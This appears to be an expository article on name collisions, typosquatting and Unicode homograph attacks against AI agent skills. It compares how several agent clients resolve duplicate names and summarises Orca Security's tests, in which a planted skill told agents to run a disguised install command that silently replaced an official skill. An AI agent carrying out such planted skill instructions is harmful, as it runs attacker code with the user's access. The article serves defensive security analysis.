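# Skill name collisions and homograph attacks in AI agent systems

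## What a skill is and where its name is used

Skill name collisions and homograph attacks are ways of getting an AI agent to follow malicious instructions instead of trusted ones. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by reading files, running commands and calling online services. An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that tells an agent how to do one kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms. People and programs use a skill's name to find, install and invoke it. A name collision occurs when two skills have exactly the same name where each name should identify only one skill. In a homograph attack, the two names look the same on screen but contain different characters. Attackers also use misspellings of trusted names and names that suggest a trusted publisher. In each case, the agent ends up following the wrong skill with all the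 access its user has given it.

Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) count several dozen agent products that have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Such a product, called the skill's client, finds skills on the user's machine, lists them for the model and loads the one that the model or the user picks.

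### What the folder contains and who publishes it

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in a skill, SKILL.md. The file starts with a short header that must give a name and a description, followed by free-form instructions. The name can have at most 64 characters, which must be lowercase letters, digits or hyphens, and it must match the name of the skill's folder. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Subfolders can hold scripts, reference documents and templates. One of the specification's examples is a skill named `pdf-processing`, with the description "Extract PDF text, fill forms, merge files. Use when handling PDFs."

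The header has no required field for the publisher. The example lists `author: example-org` in its optional metadata, but the skill's author types that line, and the format doesn't tie it to an account.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R), where C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy that produces its actions, T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface through which an agent calls it, including its name. A skill differs from a tool, which performs a single operation such as a web search, and from a prompt template, which is a fixed piece of text. In a SKILL.md file, C is mostly the prose of the description and R is little more than the name, so an agent picks a skill by its description and name, both written by the skill's author.

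Some skills come from large companies. Anthropic supplies skills for PDF files and spreadsheets, and OpenAI maintains a first-party set. Teams also commit skills to their own code repositories, and in April 2026 GitHub launched a command that installs skills from repositories (GitHub, 2026). Strangers publish too, mostly through registries, which are public catalogues where users search for and install skills. According to *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), the registry ClawHub accepts publishers whose accounts are a week old, while another, SkillsMP, indexes public repositories. Li and colleagues found no mandatory security review at the major marketplaces, and a single campaign placed over a thousand malicious skills in one of them. ClawHub runs automated scans and has moderators, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, but publishing there remains open.

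### Why a skill acts with the agent's permissions

When the client loads a skill, the instructions enter the model's context (the text the model works from), and the model carries them out with the tools it already has. The skill has no account or permissions of its own, but if the agent can run shell commands and read the user's home folder, an instruction in the skill can make it do both.

Li and colleagues put this in set notation. Let A be the set of all actions open to the agent, and D the set of actions that a particular skill declares. For `pdf-processing`, D might cover reading PDF files and writing the results, whereas A also includes reading the user's SSH keys and sending them over the network. Installing the skill grants all of A, including in later sessions. The model may not see what a bundled script does, because only the script's output returns to the context.

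The damage a skill can do depends on the client that runs it. The same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service but, by default, with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code now also offers isolation modes. A skill's header may list tools under `allowed-tools`, which Claude Code then lets the model use without asking for permission during the turn that calls the skill. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* warns that this works even for a skill in a project folder the user has never marked as trusted, at least in non-interactive runs.

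Clients differ in how much priority they give a skill's instructions. Li and colleagues describe them as having the same authority as the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions to the model. OpenAI's *Skills* gives them the same priority as other user input. Even user-level priority is enough to direct a task, and OpenAI advises developers to treat skills as privileged code and not to let consumers choose freely from an open catalogue.

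Ordinary software packages carry a similar risk, but a malicious package usually runs when someone installs or imports it, while a malicious skill runs during a task the user requested. *MalSkillBench* (2026) points out that the attacker can then disguise credential theft as "authentication setup". This gives attackers a reason to impersonate a skill whose name users trust.

### Where the name is read

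Suppose a publisher, example-org, offers a skill named `pdf-processing` and a user wants it. People and programs read the name at several points between the registry and the finished task, and they do not all compare the same thing.

| Step | Who or what reads the name | What the reader compares |
|---|---|---|
| Registry search | Search engine | The query with the text of each listing |
| Choice of a result | Person or model | The listed name, publisher and popularity with what they expect |
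| Install command | Install program | The typed string with registry records or the contents of a repository |
| Update or removal | Install program | The typed name with the installed skills |
| Start of a session | Client's lookup table | The name in each SKILL.md with the names already stored |
| Choice for a task | Model | The user's request with the listed names and descriptions |
| Typed command | Client's lookup table | The typed name with the stored names |
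| Permission check | Client | The name in the user's rule with the name of the skill |

Users start by searching for a skill. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub's search converts the query and the listings into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are close. A search for help with PDF forms can therefore return any skill that claims to fill them, whatever its name. On skills.sh, a directory run by the web company Vercel, users can search by keyword or browse a leaderboard ranked partly by install counts. In both places, a malicious skill can appear beside the trusted one without breaking any rule about names.

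A ClawHub listing shows a skill's owner, download figures and scan result. The publisher separately sets a display name for people and a "slug" that the install program uses. A person choosing a skill can therefore recognise the display name and still install a slug that belongs to somebody else.

Often the agent chooses which skill to install. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes three ways this can go: the agent may generate a slug and install it without searching, search and take the top result, or show the user a list. In the experiments, agents never showed a list. A warning on the listing page doesn't help a user whose agent skips the page. Vercel's *find-skills*, a skill for finding other skills, tells agents to check skills before recommending them and to prefer those with at least 1,000 installs, well-known publishers and popular repositories. But Li and colleagues consider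 inflating download figures an ordinary ability of attackers.

The install command is stricter, since the program looks for the string it receives. The user would type `npx skills add example-org/agent-skills --skill pdf-processing` with Vercel's program, or `openclaw skills install @example-org/pdf-processing` for ClawHub. Both commands include the publisher, so a stranger's skill with the same short name does not match. But if the user copied the wrong publisher from a search result, or the model supplied the wrong one, the program will install the wrong skill without an error.

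After that, the name mostly no longer includes the publisher. The program writes a folder such as `~/.claude/skills/pdf-processing/`, and the format doesn't allow a slash or an @ sign in a skill's name. The commands for updating and removing a skill in Vercel's *skills* take the bare name. OpenClaw records where a skill came from so that a later update uses the same listing, but that record is separate from the name in SKILL.md.

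A user can also acquire a skill without searching for it or running an install command. A cloned repository may contain a skill folder such as `.agents/skills/pdf-processing/`, which no registry has checked, in a location that many clients scan. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for client developers, suggests loading such project skills only after the user has marked the project as trusted.

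When a session starts, the client scans its skill folders and, if it follows the guide, stores each skill's name, description and path in a table keyed by name. The table holds one entry per name, so the client needs a precedence rule to choose between two skills named `pdf-processing`. Codex instead keeps both, and both can appear in its menus. The name comes from the header of SKILL.md. The specification requires it to match the folder name, but clients that follow the guide warn about a mismatch and load the skill anyway. A skill in a folder named `notes-helper` could therefore enter the table as `pdf-processing`, and a user who looked only at folder names would miss it.

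### The three loading stages

The client does not give the model every installed skill in full. The Agent Skills guide sets out three stages, with costs in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes:

| Stage | What enters the context | When | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalog | Name and description | Start of the session | 50–100 tokens per skill |
| Instructions | Full text of SKILL.md | Activation | Under 5,000 tokens recommended |
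| Resources | Scripts, references and other files | When the instructions refer to them | Varies |

The skill catalog is the list of installed skills that the model sees from the start. Twenty skills take up 1,000 to 2,000 tokens in the catalog, whereas loading all their instructions could take up to 100,000 tokens if each set were the recommended maximum length. Activation loads one skill's full instructions into the context. The model opens further files only when it needs them. For example, Anthropic keeps the form-filling instructions for its PDF skill in a separate file, which the model opens when it has a form to fill.

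This saves a lot of context, but the model chooses a skill before reading its instructions. Li and colleagues write the choice as a function r(q, m), where q is the user's request and m is the skill's name and description. The function returns 1 if the model judges the skill relevant and 0 if not. The publisher is not part of m. The catalog may include the file's path, but its location on disk is little evidence of who wrote the skill. A correct entry in the lookup table does not protect this choice, because a malicious skill under another name can have its own entry and a description that fits the request better.

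The model doesn't always see every skill's full description. By default, Claude Code limits the catalog to 1% of the model's context window. When the list is too long, it keeps every name but drops descriptions, starting with the skills the user calls least. According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, Codex has a limit of roughly 2%. Codex shortens descriptions first and may then omit some skills.

Once the model has chosen a skill, it either opens the file at the listed path or passes the skill's name to an activation tool, which looks the name up in the client's table. The client also uses this table when a user types `/pdf-processing` in Claude Code or `$pdf-processing` in Codex, but in that case the model doesn't choose the skill. If the table entry points to the wrong folder, even a correctly spelled name will lead there.

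Permission rules in Claude Code also work by name. The rule `Skill(pdf-processing)` lets the model call that skill without asking the user, and it would also match a substitute that had taken over the name. If a project contains a skill named `verify` or `simplify` that the model is free to call, recent versions of Claude Code instruct the model to run it before most commits.

### Four relations between a trusted and a malicious name

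The trusted skill in this example is `example-org/pdf-processing`, where `example-org` is the publisher. A malicious skill's name can relate to this name in one of four ways.

- Identical: a stranger's repository contains another skill named `pdf-processing`.
- Visually identical: in `pdf-рrocessing` the second "p" is a letter of the Cyrillic alphabet.
- Slightly different: `pdf-procesing` lacks an "s". Registering a near-copy of this kind is typosquatting.
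- Different, but suggesting the same publisher: `example-org-official/form-filler` borrows the organisation's name. Using a trusted name as the publisher part is scope squatting.

Near-copied names have already appeared among real malicious skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) lists one named `clawhud`, which differs by one letter from the name of the registry that hosted it.

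The relation between two names determines whether a person, a program or a model is likely to confuse them. A lookup that ignores the publisher can't distinguish skills with identical names, but an install command that includes the publisher prefix can. A Cyrillic letter deceives a person, but a program that compares character codes treats the names as different. The missing "s" can mislead a person who types or skims the name, or a model that writes the slug from memory. A program can't detect `example-org-official` by looking for closely matching skill names, and the risk depends on who owns the account. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* notes that anyone can claim a skill is "official" and that enforcement depends on the marketplace.

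### The threat model

The attacker here is an ordinary member of the public. They can open an account at a registry, publish skills there and edit them later. They can also get a folder onto the user's disk, for instance in a repository the user clones. They write the malicious skill's name, description and instructions, and can try the same public agents their victims use to learn which names those agents produce. They cannot change the model, and they have no other access to the user's machine before the agent loads their skill.

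The attacks covered here all depend on a person or program accepting one publisher's skill as another's. The attackers also do not control the trusted publisher's account. Li and colleagues include account takeovers in their threat model, and these are a serious danger, but comparing names would not catch a skill released from the real account because its name and publisher are both real.

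## Two skills with the same name

A lookup table keyed by name has room for only one `code-review`. If a user has two skills with that name, some clients use one and hide the other, some keep both, and some fail to offer either. A skill that takes effect while the other sits unused on disk is said to shadow it. Worse, an install program can overwrite the old skill with the new one, leaving the client no second copy to fall back on.

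### The precedence rule

Agent Skills advises client developers to choose between same-named skills by a fixed rule. Skills in the project folder override those in the user's home folder, which the guide calls "the universal convention across existing implementations". Two skills with the same name can also exist at the same level, because many clients scan both their own skill folder and the shared `.agents/skills/` folder. The client may then keep either the first or the last one it finds, as long as it is consistent. Either way, it should log a warning so that the user knows one skill has hidden another.

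Suppose a user has a personal skill named `code-review` and clones a repository, `example-app`, to try it out. The repository contains an attacker's skill, also named `code-review`. The client scans the home folder and stores this entry:

```
code-review → /home/user/.agents/skills/code-review/SKILL.md
```

It then scans the project, finds the name again, and replaces the entry:

```
code-review → /home/user/example-app/.agents/skills/code-review/SKILL.md
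```

If the user's skill is public, the attacker can copy its description word for word. The catalog given to the model is then the same as before, except for the file path, which some clients leave out. When the user asks for a review or types `/code-review`, the client loads the attacker's instructions, even though nobody has misread a name.

The model may have no chance to detect anything odd in those instructions. A Claude Code skill can contain a shell command, and according to Anthropic, the client runs the command and inserts its output before the model sees the text.

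The guide's other safeguard, the trust check on project folders, would keep the personal `code-review` active until the user trusted the new repository. But users usually trust a folder so they can build or run its code, and that trust also enables the repository's skills. A later `git pull` can add a skill to a folder the user already trusts. The guide also only asks developers to "consider" the trust check, so a client can follow the guide's precedence rule without the check.

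### How the clients resolve a collision

Claude Code reverses the supposedly universal order. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, written in February 2026, lists its priorities from highest to lowest as enterprise, user and project, and Anthropic still documented that order in November. Enterprise skills are those an organisation's administrators deploy to its machines. In the example above, Claude Code would keep using the personal `code-review` and ignore the repository's.

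This protects skills that the user has installed personally, but not those that come with the program. Claude Code has a bundled `code-review` skill, and a skill at any of the three levels replaces a bundled skill with the same name. A user who has no personal copy and types `/code-review` in the cloned repository gets the attacker's instructions. The bundled alias `/review` still works as before. Built-in commands, most of which run fixed code instead of prompting the model, can be replaced in the same way in a local terminal session. A project skill named `usage` replaces `/usage`, but the alias `/cost` still runs the original.

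A repository can also replace a skill that only the user can start with one that the model can start by itself. The bundled `/verify`, which builds and runs the user's application to check a change, starts only when the user types the command. The instruction to run `verify` before most commits doesn't apply to the bundled skill, but it does apply to a project skill of the same name that the model is allowed to call.

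In other cases Claude Code keeps both copies and gives one a longer name. Skills from plugins, which are installable packages of extensions, have the plugin's name as a prefix, as in `/my-plugin:review`. If the root of a repository and its `apps/web` folder both have a `deploy` skill, `/deploy` runs the one at the root and `/apps/web:deploy` runs the other. Skills that the client downloads from the user's claude.ai account lose their short name if any other command uses it, but keep a full name such as `/anthropic-skills:deploy`. Claude Code does not load local skills that use this prefix. Its `/skills` menu shows why a downloaded skill has lost its short name. There is no mention of such a notice in the rules for enterprise, personal and project skills.

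According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex keeps both copies. The list given to the model includes each skill's path, so the two entries differ at least there. OpenOxide's *Skills & SKILL.md*, a comparison of several clients' source code from February 2026, adds that typing `$code-review` selects a skill only if the name is unambiguous, so with two copies the user has to specify one by its path. OpenOxide also lists Codex as resolving name collisions by rank, with repository skills first and administrators' skills last. If that means one copy is dropped, it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, and the check for ambiguous names would rarely be needed.

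In Gemini CLI, the attacker's copy in the workspace takes precedence. Google's *Managing Agent Skills* ranks workspace skills first, followed by user skills, extension skills and built-in skills. Google relies on consent to limit the danger. The client asks the user to confirm the source when installing a skill from a remote address, and the agent must ask permission every time it activates a skill. If a skill arrives in a cloned repository, the client doesn't ask the user to confirm its source. The agent still asks permission to activate it, but a user who has just asked for a code review expects a request to activate `code-review`, so the request helps only if it also shows where the skill came from.

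Gemini CLI notifies users when slash commands conflict. However, according to its bug report *fix(cli): reset slash-command conflict dedupe when conflicts reappear* (2026), the program keeps a record of every conflict it has reported for as long as it runs, so it doesn't notify users again if a conflict goes away and comes back.

When skills share a name, OpenClaw also uses the copy in the agent's workspace first, followed by skills for agents in the project, the user's personal agent skills, managed skills, bundled skills and finally any extra folders the user has configured. OpenClaw (2026) loads plugin skills with the extra folders, so any bundled, managed, agent or workspace skill with the same name overrides them. This order is sensible for third-party packages because a new plugin can't take over the name of a skill already in one of those places.

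OpenClaw users can also restrict an agent to a list of permitted skills, but the list identifies skills only by name, such as `github` or `weather`. The precedence rule determines which copy a name refers to. If the user has permitted `code-review` and a malicious workspace copy takes precedence, the agent may use that copy.

| Client | Which copy wins | Are both available? | Warning to the user | Plugin or extension skills | Skills and commands supplied with the client |
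|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Enterprise, then personal, then project | Not across these three levels; nested and added folders get a longer name | A note for skills synced from claude.ai; the rules for other skills mention none | Both load, the plugin's under a prefix | Any of the three levels replaces bundled skills and, in a local terminal, built-in commands; aliases keep working |
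| Codex | Neither | Yes | None mentioned | No collision rule given | Bundled skills follow the same no-merge rule; no rule given for commands |
| Gemini CLI | Workspace, then user, extension, built-in | No | Notice of slash-command conflicts, once per process | Override built-in skills, lose to user and workspace skills | Built-in skills lose to all others; no rule given for commands |
| OpenClaw | Workspace, then project agent, personal agent, managed, bundled, extra folders | No | None mentioned with the rule | Lose to workspace, agent, managed and bundled skills | Bundled skills lose to workspace, agent and managed skills |

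Gemini CLI and OpenClaw follow the convention, but Claude Code does the opposite and Codex has no override. All four share a weakness, though. In Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw, a project or workspace skill can replace one supplied by the client's maker, and in Codex it can appear beside one.

When two skills share a name, the search order and the rule for choosing a copy determine which one the agent uses. OpenOxide found that OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, scans the home folder, then the project, then other configured folders, and finally skills fetched from configured web addresses. The last copy scanned wins, so a downloaded skill can displace a local one. Grida's *Skills and Project Instructions*, a specification for agent developers, also puts web addresses last in the search order, but the first copy wins, so a downloaded skill can't displace anything. Both designs log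 a warning. OpenOxide still describes OpenCode's shadowing as potentially silent, which is fair because a user who doesn't open the log will see one working skill and no sign of the other.

A collision can also make a skill unavailable. *Workspace Skill Resolution Issue with Identical Skill Names*, a bug report on the Cursor code editor's forum, reports that when two repositories in a workspace both define `my_skill`, neither copy appears in the slash menu. The reporter asked for a way to tell the two apart. Hiding both copies is safer than silently running the wrong one, but it would let a hostile repository disable a skill by reusing its name.

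### When the declared name differs from the folder name

Two folders in the same place can't have the same name. If every client enforced the specification's rule that a skill's declared name must match its folder's name, two skills directly inside the same skills folder could never collide. Collisions would occur only between locations, such as the home folder and the project, and a precedence rule could use the location to choose between the skills.

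However, clients that follow the Agent Skills guide only warn about a mismatched name or one longer than 64 characters. They skip a skill only if its description is missing or its header is unreadable. The guide allows this so that users can load skills written for other clients, and it classes a mismatched name as a cosmetic issue.

Where the client uses the declared name as the key in its table, the mismatch is more than cosmetic. Consider these two folders, which a file browser would show side by side without any sign of conflict:

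```
~/.agents/skills/code-review/SKILL.md     name: code-review
~/.agents/skills/notes-helper/SKILL.md    name: code-review
```

Both are user-level skills, so a rule that ranks project skills against user skills can't choose between them. The client falls back on the order in which it found them, and the guide allows either the first or the last to take precedence. The trust check doesn't help either, because it applies to project folders. A user who installed `notes-helper` for taking notes may have unknowingly replaced their code review skill. The mismatch warning and the collision warning would both apply, and a client that showed them together would give the user a strong clue that this had happened.

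Claude Code has changed how it handles this case. In August 2026, according to Anthropic, the folder name became the command, and the declared name was only a label in listings. The second folder above would have run as `/notes-helper`, even if the menu displayed something else. By November, Anthropic had made the declared name work as a command too, unless another command already uses it, so the `notes-helper` skill would not take `/code-review` from the folder of that name or from the bundled skill. This gives skill authors most of the convenience of choosing any name, and it is safer than letting the last copy take the name. It helps less when a trusted skill's own declared name differs from its folder name, because the skill may lose the declared name when another command claims it.

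### Overwriting an installed skill

Precedence rules choose among the copies of a skill that a client finds. In 2026 Orca Security, a cloud security company, tested what happens earlier, when an install program puts a second skill with the same name on the disk. Orca doesn't name the marketplace, but it describes an install program that fetches skills from GitHub and a website that shows install counts and the results of several security scanners. This description fits skills.sh and Vercel's install program.

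The researchers found four weaknesses, one of which directly concerns names. Installing a skill silently replaced any installed skill with the same name, even if the two came from different repositories. The program didn't ask for confirmation or show a comparison of the files. An attacker could therefore replace a user's copy of a popular official skill by publishing another under the same name and getting the user, or the user's agent, to install it.

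The other three weaknesses made that easier. Each web request to an address with no login requirement or rate limit raised the install count by one, so a short script could make a skill look popular. The marketplace scanned a skill when it first appeared and again when it passed a popularity threshold, and displayed the old result in between. The update command updated every installed skill at once, with no way to review the changes or stay on a particular version.

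Orca Security combined these into three attacks. In the first, the researchers published a harmless skill, waited for it to pass the scan, then added malicious instructions to its repository. They inflated its install count to several thousand, which made it look popular on the marketplace's home page. Real users installed the altered version while the site still displayed the clean result. The skill was eventually flagged. The inflated count should have sped this up, since popularity triggers the second scan, but the researchers don't give the threshold or say how long the flag took.

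The second attack used the name collision. The researchers published another skill that looked harmless and stayed on the marketplace. Its instructions told the agent to run a command that looked like an update check but installed a separate skill, with usage reporting turned off so that the installation did not appear in the marketplace's figures. The installed skill had the same name as a widely used one maintained by the marketplace's operator, and it replaced the official copy on the user's machine.

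The first skill's listing would have shown a name unrelated to the official one, but the user's list of installed skills would afterwards have shown the official name, as expected. Removing the first skill would not have restored the official one. Any permission the user had granted by name would also have carried over to the replacement.

The third attack relied on updates. An attacker publishes a useful skill, inflates its count, and adds malicious instructions days or weeks later. Users who run the update command receive those instructions along with updates to all their other skills.

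To see whether the attacks worked outside the laboratory, Orca Security had its test skills send back the IP address and hostname of each machine they ran on. The resulting log listed machines of different types on different networks. The researchers conclude that all three attacks led to code execution on users' systems.

This is good evidence that agents on real machines followed the instructions. It doesn't show how often the attacks succeed, because the write-up doesn't total the machines, divide them among the three attacks, or compare them with the number of installations. It also doesn't record which clients and models were involved or how many agents declined to run the command. To assess name collisions in particular, readers would need to know how many of the machines had the official skill installed and lost it. Some of the lines could also come from researchers or automated scanners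 running the skill in a test environment, which would produce the same kind of callback.

The effect of a precedence rule depends on where the install program puts the new copy. Vercel's program installs into the current project by default and into the home folder if the user adds an option. If a user with a trusted `pdf-processing` in the home folder installs a malicious one into a project, both copies exist. Claude Code would keep using the trusted copy, Gemini CLI would switch to the malicious one, and Codex could show both. If the malicious copy instead overwrites the trusted one in the home folder, all three clients find only the malicious copy. Claude Code's preference for personal skills then helps the attacker, because Claude Code would also choose the malicious copy over any clean copy in a project.

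Replacing one skill can affect several clients, because Vercel's recommended installation method keeps a single copy of each skill and links every client's folder to it. The change may also take effect quickly. Claude Code watches its skill folders and picks up edits during a session. The Agent Skills guide allows clients to read a skill's instructions from disk at each activation, which would have the same effect. A client that follows Grida's specification fixes its list of skills at the start of a session, but this only delays a newly added skill until the next session.

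### What has changed in the install program

If the program Orca Security tested was Vercel's, Vercel has since dealt with part of the update problem. Vercel's documentation shows that users can now update a single skill by name with the command `npx skills update my-skill`. Releasebot's *skills Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists two further changes in a release after version 1.8.1 (10 November 2026). The program can install a skill under a new name with the `--rename` option, and its lockfile, which records installed skills, now includes the exact version of the source repository.

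The rename option lets users keep two skills that would otherwise collide, but only if they know about the collision beforehand. Neither Vercel's documentation nor the changelog for that release mentions a warning before the program overwrites a skill from another source. It is therefore uncertain whether the silent replacement still works, and repeating the test on the current version would settle it.

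Even a confirmation prompt might not have stopped the second attack, because Vercel's program has a `-y` option that skips all such prompts. The option is intended for automated builds, but an agent following malicious instructions can include it in the command. Orca Security recommends that marketplaces alert users when a new skill would override one from a different source. For that to work when an agent installs the skill, the alert has to reach the user, or the program has to refuse to install the new skill until the user removes the old one.

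### Keeping local changes without silent replacement

Overriding lets a team replace `code-review` with a version that checks the rules of its own codebase, so its members don't have to remember a different command in every project. Claude Code also uses overriding. When its bundled `/verify` skill has worked out how to build and launch an application, it can save the steps as a project skill, which then replaces the bundled one at the root of that repository. The saved version is likely to be more useful there than general instructions. If a client banned same-named skills, users would probably edit the originals instead, which makes later updates harder.

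These uses still work if the user knows about the replacement and agrees to it. The team that wrote its own review skill can tell new members to expect it, but the user who cloned `example-app` received no such notice.

Changing the order of precedence doesn't solve this. Putting the project first lets a cloned repository replace the user's skills, although only in sessions in that repository. Putting the user first protects against the repository but gives a malicious skill in the home folder priority in every project. Giving enterprise skills the highest priority protects better, because an ordinary attacker can't write to the administrators' folder, but it helps only organisations that deploy such skills.

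It is better to give one of the skills a longer name. When a skill from an added folder clashes with an existing one, Claude Code leaves the short name with the existing skill and gives the new one a longer name, such as `/cli:verify`. Applied to cloned repositories, the same rule would keep `/code-review` for the user's existing copy and offer the project's version as `/example-app:code-review`. The client could then let the user assign the short name to the project's version within that project. It would need to store this choice outside the repository, since an attacker who controls the repository could otherwise make the choice for the user. Each override would require one extra decision, which seems a small burden for a team that uses the same few repositories every day.

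Codex's approach also keeps both skills and avoids choosing between them on weak evidence. However, when the user hasn't named a skill, the model must choose between the two entries and may choose badly. A typed command is safer because the user has to pick a path if the name is ambiguous.

A reserved name is the simplest protection for the skills that come with a client. Claude Code already has one for skills from the user's claude.ai account, and the aliases of its bundled skills work similarly, since a project skill can't take them over. If every bundled skill had a reserved full name, users could reliably run the original while a project could still customise the short name. This wouldn't help people who type the short name out of habit, so the client would still need to show which copy it was about to run.

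The install program needs a separate rule. It could compare the new skill's source with the recorded source of the installed one, allow the replacement if they match, and otherwise refuse and suggest another name. Vercel's program has `--rename` and a lockfile, which are some of the parts this rule needs. The rule would have blocked the replacement in the second attack as Orca Security carried it out.

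It would not block every version of that attack, because the agent was already following malicious instructions when it ran the install command. Embrace The Red points out that an agent that can create files can write new skills for itself and for other agents. The agent could edit the official skill's folder directly, without calling the install program. Preventing that requires a sandbox or file permissions that stop the agent from writing to its own skill folders.

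## Names that look the same but are spelled with different characters

Look-alike names don't usually collide, because a client that finds both `pdf-processing` and an imitation stores two entries. Neither skill hides the other, so the attacker needs a person or a model to pick the imitation.

### How homograph attacks began

Computers store text as numbers. Nearly all software uses the Unicode standard, which gives each character a number called a code point, written in hexadecimal after "U+". The Latin letter o is U+006F and the Cyrillic letter о is U+043E. A font supplies the shape, or glyph, for each character, and most fonts draw these two letters the same way, which makes them homoglyphs. *Data interference* (2025), a study of errors in digital text collections, defines homoglyphs to include characters whose glyphs are only very similar, so a pair may deceive readers in one font but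 not in another.

Unicode can't simply merge letters that look alike, because programs then couldn't reliably convert them to lowercase. For example, the Latin capital B and the Cyrillic capital В look the same, but their lowercase forms are b and в.

Homoglyphs became a security problem when domain names, previously limited to unaccented Latin letters, digits and hyphens, began to allow other characters. In 2001 Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher at the Technion registered a version of microsoft.com that contained Cyrillic letters. In 2005 a demonstration at a hacker conference used a Cyrillic "a" in paypal.com, and browsers that supported the new names opened a different site. In 2017 criminals registered a copy of adobe.com with a dot under the "b" and used it to spread a trojan.

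Browser makers responded by changing what the address bar shows. Every internationalised domain name also has a form called Punycode, written in ASCII, a set of 128 characters whose only letters are the unaccented Latin ones. If the last letter of "wikipedia" is Cyrillic, for example, the domain's Punycode form is `xn--wikipedi-86g.org`. Firefox and Chrome came to show Punycode when a name mixed alphabets in a suspicious way. In April 2017, Chrome, Firefox and Opera still displayed names written wholly in Cyrillic as normal, but Chrome tightened its rules in version 59. Many email programs still display the Unicode form, according to *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026). The skill format doesn't define an ASCII form that a client could show in place of a suspicious name.

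### Two readings of the naming rule

The specification limits names to "unicode lowercase alphanumeric characters" and hyphens, with `a-z` and `0-9` in brackets after the quoted words. It is unclear whether the brackets list all the permitted letters and digits, which would rule out Cyrillic letters, or only give examples, which would allow lowercase letters from any alphabet. The examples of invalid names from Agent Skills don't resolve this, because they show a capital letter, a leading hyphen and a double hyphen but no letter from another alphabet.

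The format's own validator applies the wider reading. Agent Skills' *skills ref*, the project page for the library that the specification recommends for checking skills, advertises "Full Unicode support for international skill names". alephic-ai's *skref*, a translation of that library from Python into Rust with tests adapted from the original, accepts `технологии` (Russian for "technologies") and `技能` (Chinese for "skill"). A translation can differ from its original in small ways, but both projects advertise support for international names.

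Other programs apply different rules. aigent, another Rust library, accepts letters from any alphabet, and its tests include a Russian name and a Chinese name. agent-skills, also described as an implementation of the specification, permits only a–z, 0–9 and hyphens, and reports the position of any other character. According to *Security*, the documentation of a program that writes skills to disk for Claude Code, the specification requires ASCII, but the program converts some names instead of rejecting them. It changes `café-résumé` to `cafe-resume`, which may already be the name of another skill.

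The wider reading, which allows non-ASCII letters, lets a Russian-speaking team call its skill `перевод` ("translation"), as one of skref's samples does, and type the command without switching keyboards. The ASCII rule prevents this, but it also stops every attack that uses foreign letters. ASCII seems the safer choice for the name that programs look up, since the description can be in any language and a registry can show a separate display name, as ClawHub does.

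A strict validator wouldn't protect every user, because a client that follows the lenient Agent Skills guide may still load a skill whose name the validator rejected. *skills registry threat models* (2026) adds that the rules for converting equivalent spellings of a skill's name are usually unwritten.

### Four names and one validator

Before checking a name, skref converts it with NFKC, one of Unicode's standard normalization procedures. NFKC merges different encodings of the same character, such as é stored as one code point or as an e followed by an accent. It also merges characters that have the same basic meaning but look different, such as ordinary Latin letters and the full-width versions used in East Asian typesetting. It doesn't merge the Latin o with the Cyrillic о, because Unicode treats them as separate letters.

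Here are the code points of the trusted name and of three imitations, followed by the word "copy" in Latin and in Cyrillic letters:

```
pdf-processing (trusted)
  0070 0064 0066 002D 0070 0072 006F 0063 0065 0073 0073 0069 006E 0067

pdf-prоcessing (Cyrillic o)
  0070 0064 0066 002D 0070 0072 043E 0063 0065 0073 0073 0069 006E 0067

ｐｄｆ－ｐｒｏｃｅｓｓｉｎｇ (full-width)
  FF50 FF44 FF46 FF0D FF50 FF52 FF4F FF43 FF45 FF53 FF53 FF49 FF4E FF47

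pdf-[zero-width space]processing
  0070 0064 0066 002D 200B 0070 0072 006F 0063 0065 0073 0073 0069 006E 0067

copy (Latin)      0063 006F 0070 0079
сору (Cyrillic)   0441 043E 0440 0443
```

The source code of skref applies its rules in the order below. The table assumes that each skill's folder has the same spelling as its name.

| Rule | Cyrillic o | Full-width letters | Zero-width space | Cyrillic "copy" |
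|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove spaces at the ends | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Apply NFKC | No change | Becomes `pdf-processing` | No change | No change |
| At most 64 characters | Pass (14) | Pass (14) | Pass (15) | Pass (4) |
| No capital letters | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No hyphen at either end, no double hyphen | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Only letters, digits and hyphens | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
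| Same as the folder name after NFKC | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Result | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |

The name with the Cyrillic "o" passes because U+043E is a lowercase letter and skref doesn't check which alphabet a letter belongs to. A registry that relied on these rules alone would list the imitation beside the original.

NFKC converts the full-width name into the trusted name. The folder check doesn't prevent this, because skref applies NFKC to the folder's name too. Two folders, one named in ordinary letters and the other in full-width letters, can therefore be in the same skills folder and both pass. skref's check returns a list of errors, not the converted name, so the outcome depends on the client. A client that stores names as written will have two entries, while one that converts names before storing them will have an exact collision.

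According to documentation hosted by Mintlify for a similar checker, macOS stores é as two code points while Linux and Windows use one, so without normalization, a skill named `résumé` could fail the folder check after moving between machines. NFC, which is milder than NFKC and merges only different encodings of the same character, would solve that problem and keep full-width letters distinct. A validator could also reject any name that NFKC changes and require the converted spelling.

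skref rejects the zero-width space, an invisible character, because it is neither a letter nor a digit. The error message might puzzle an honest author who had pasted the character by accident. It repeats the name in quotation marks and complains of invalid characters, but the invisible character is still invisible there. The agent-skills library is more helpful, since it also gives the character's position.

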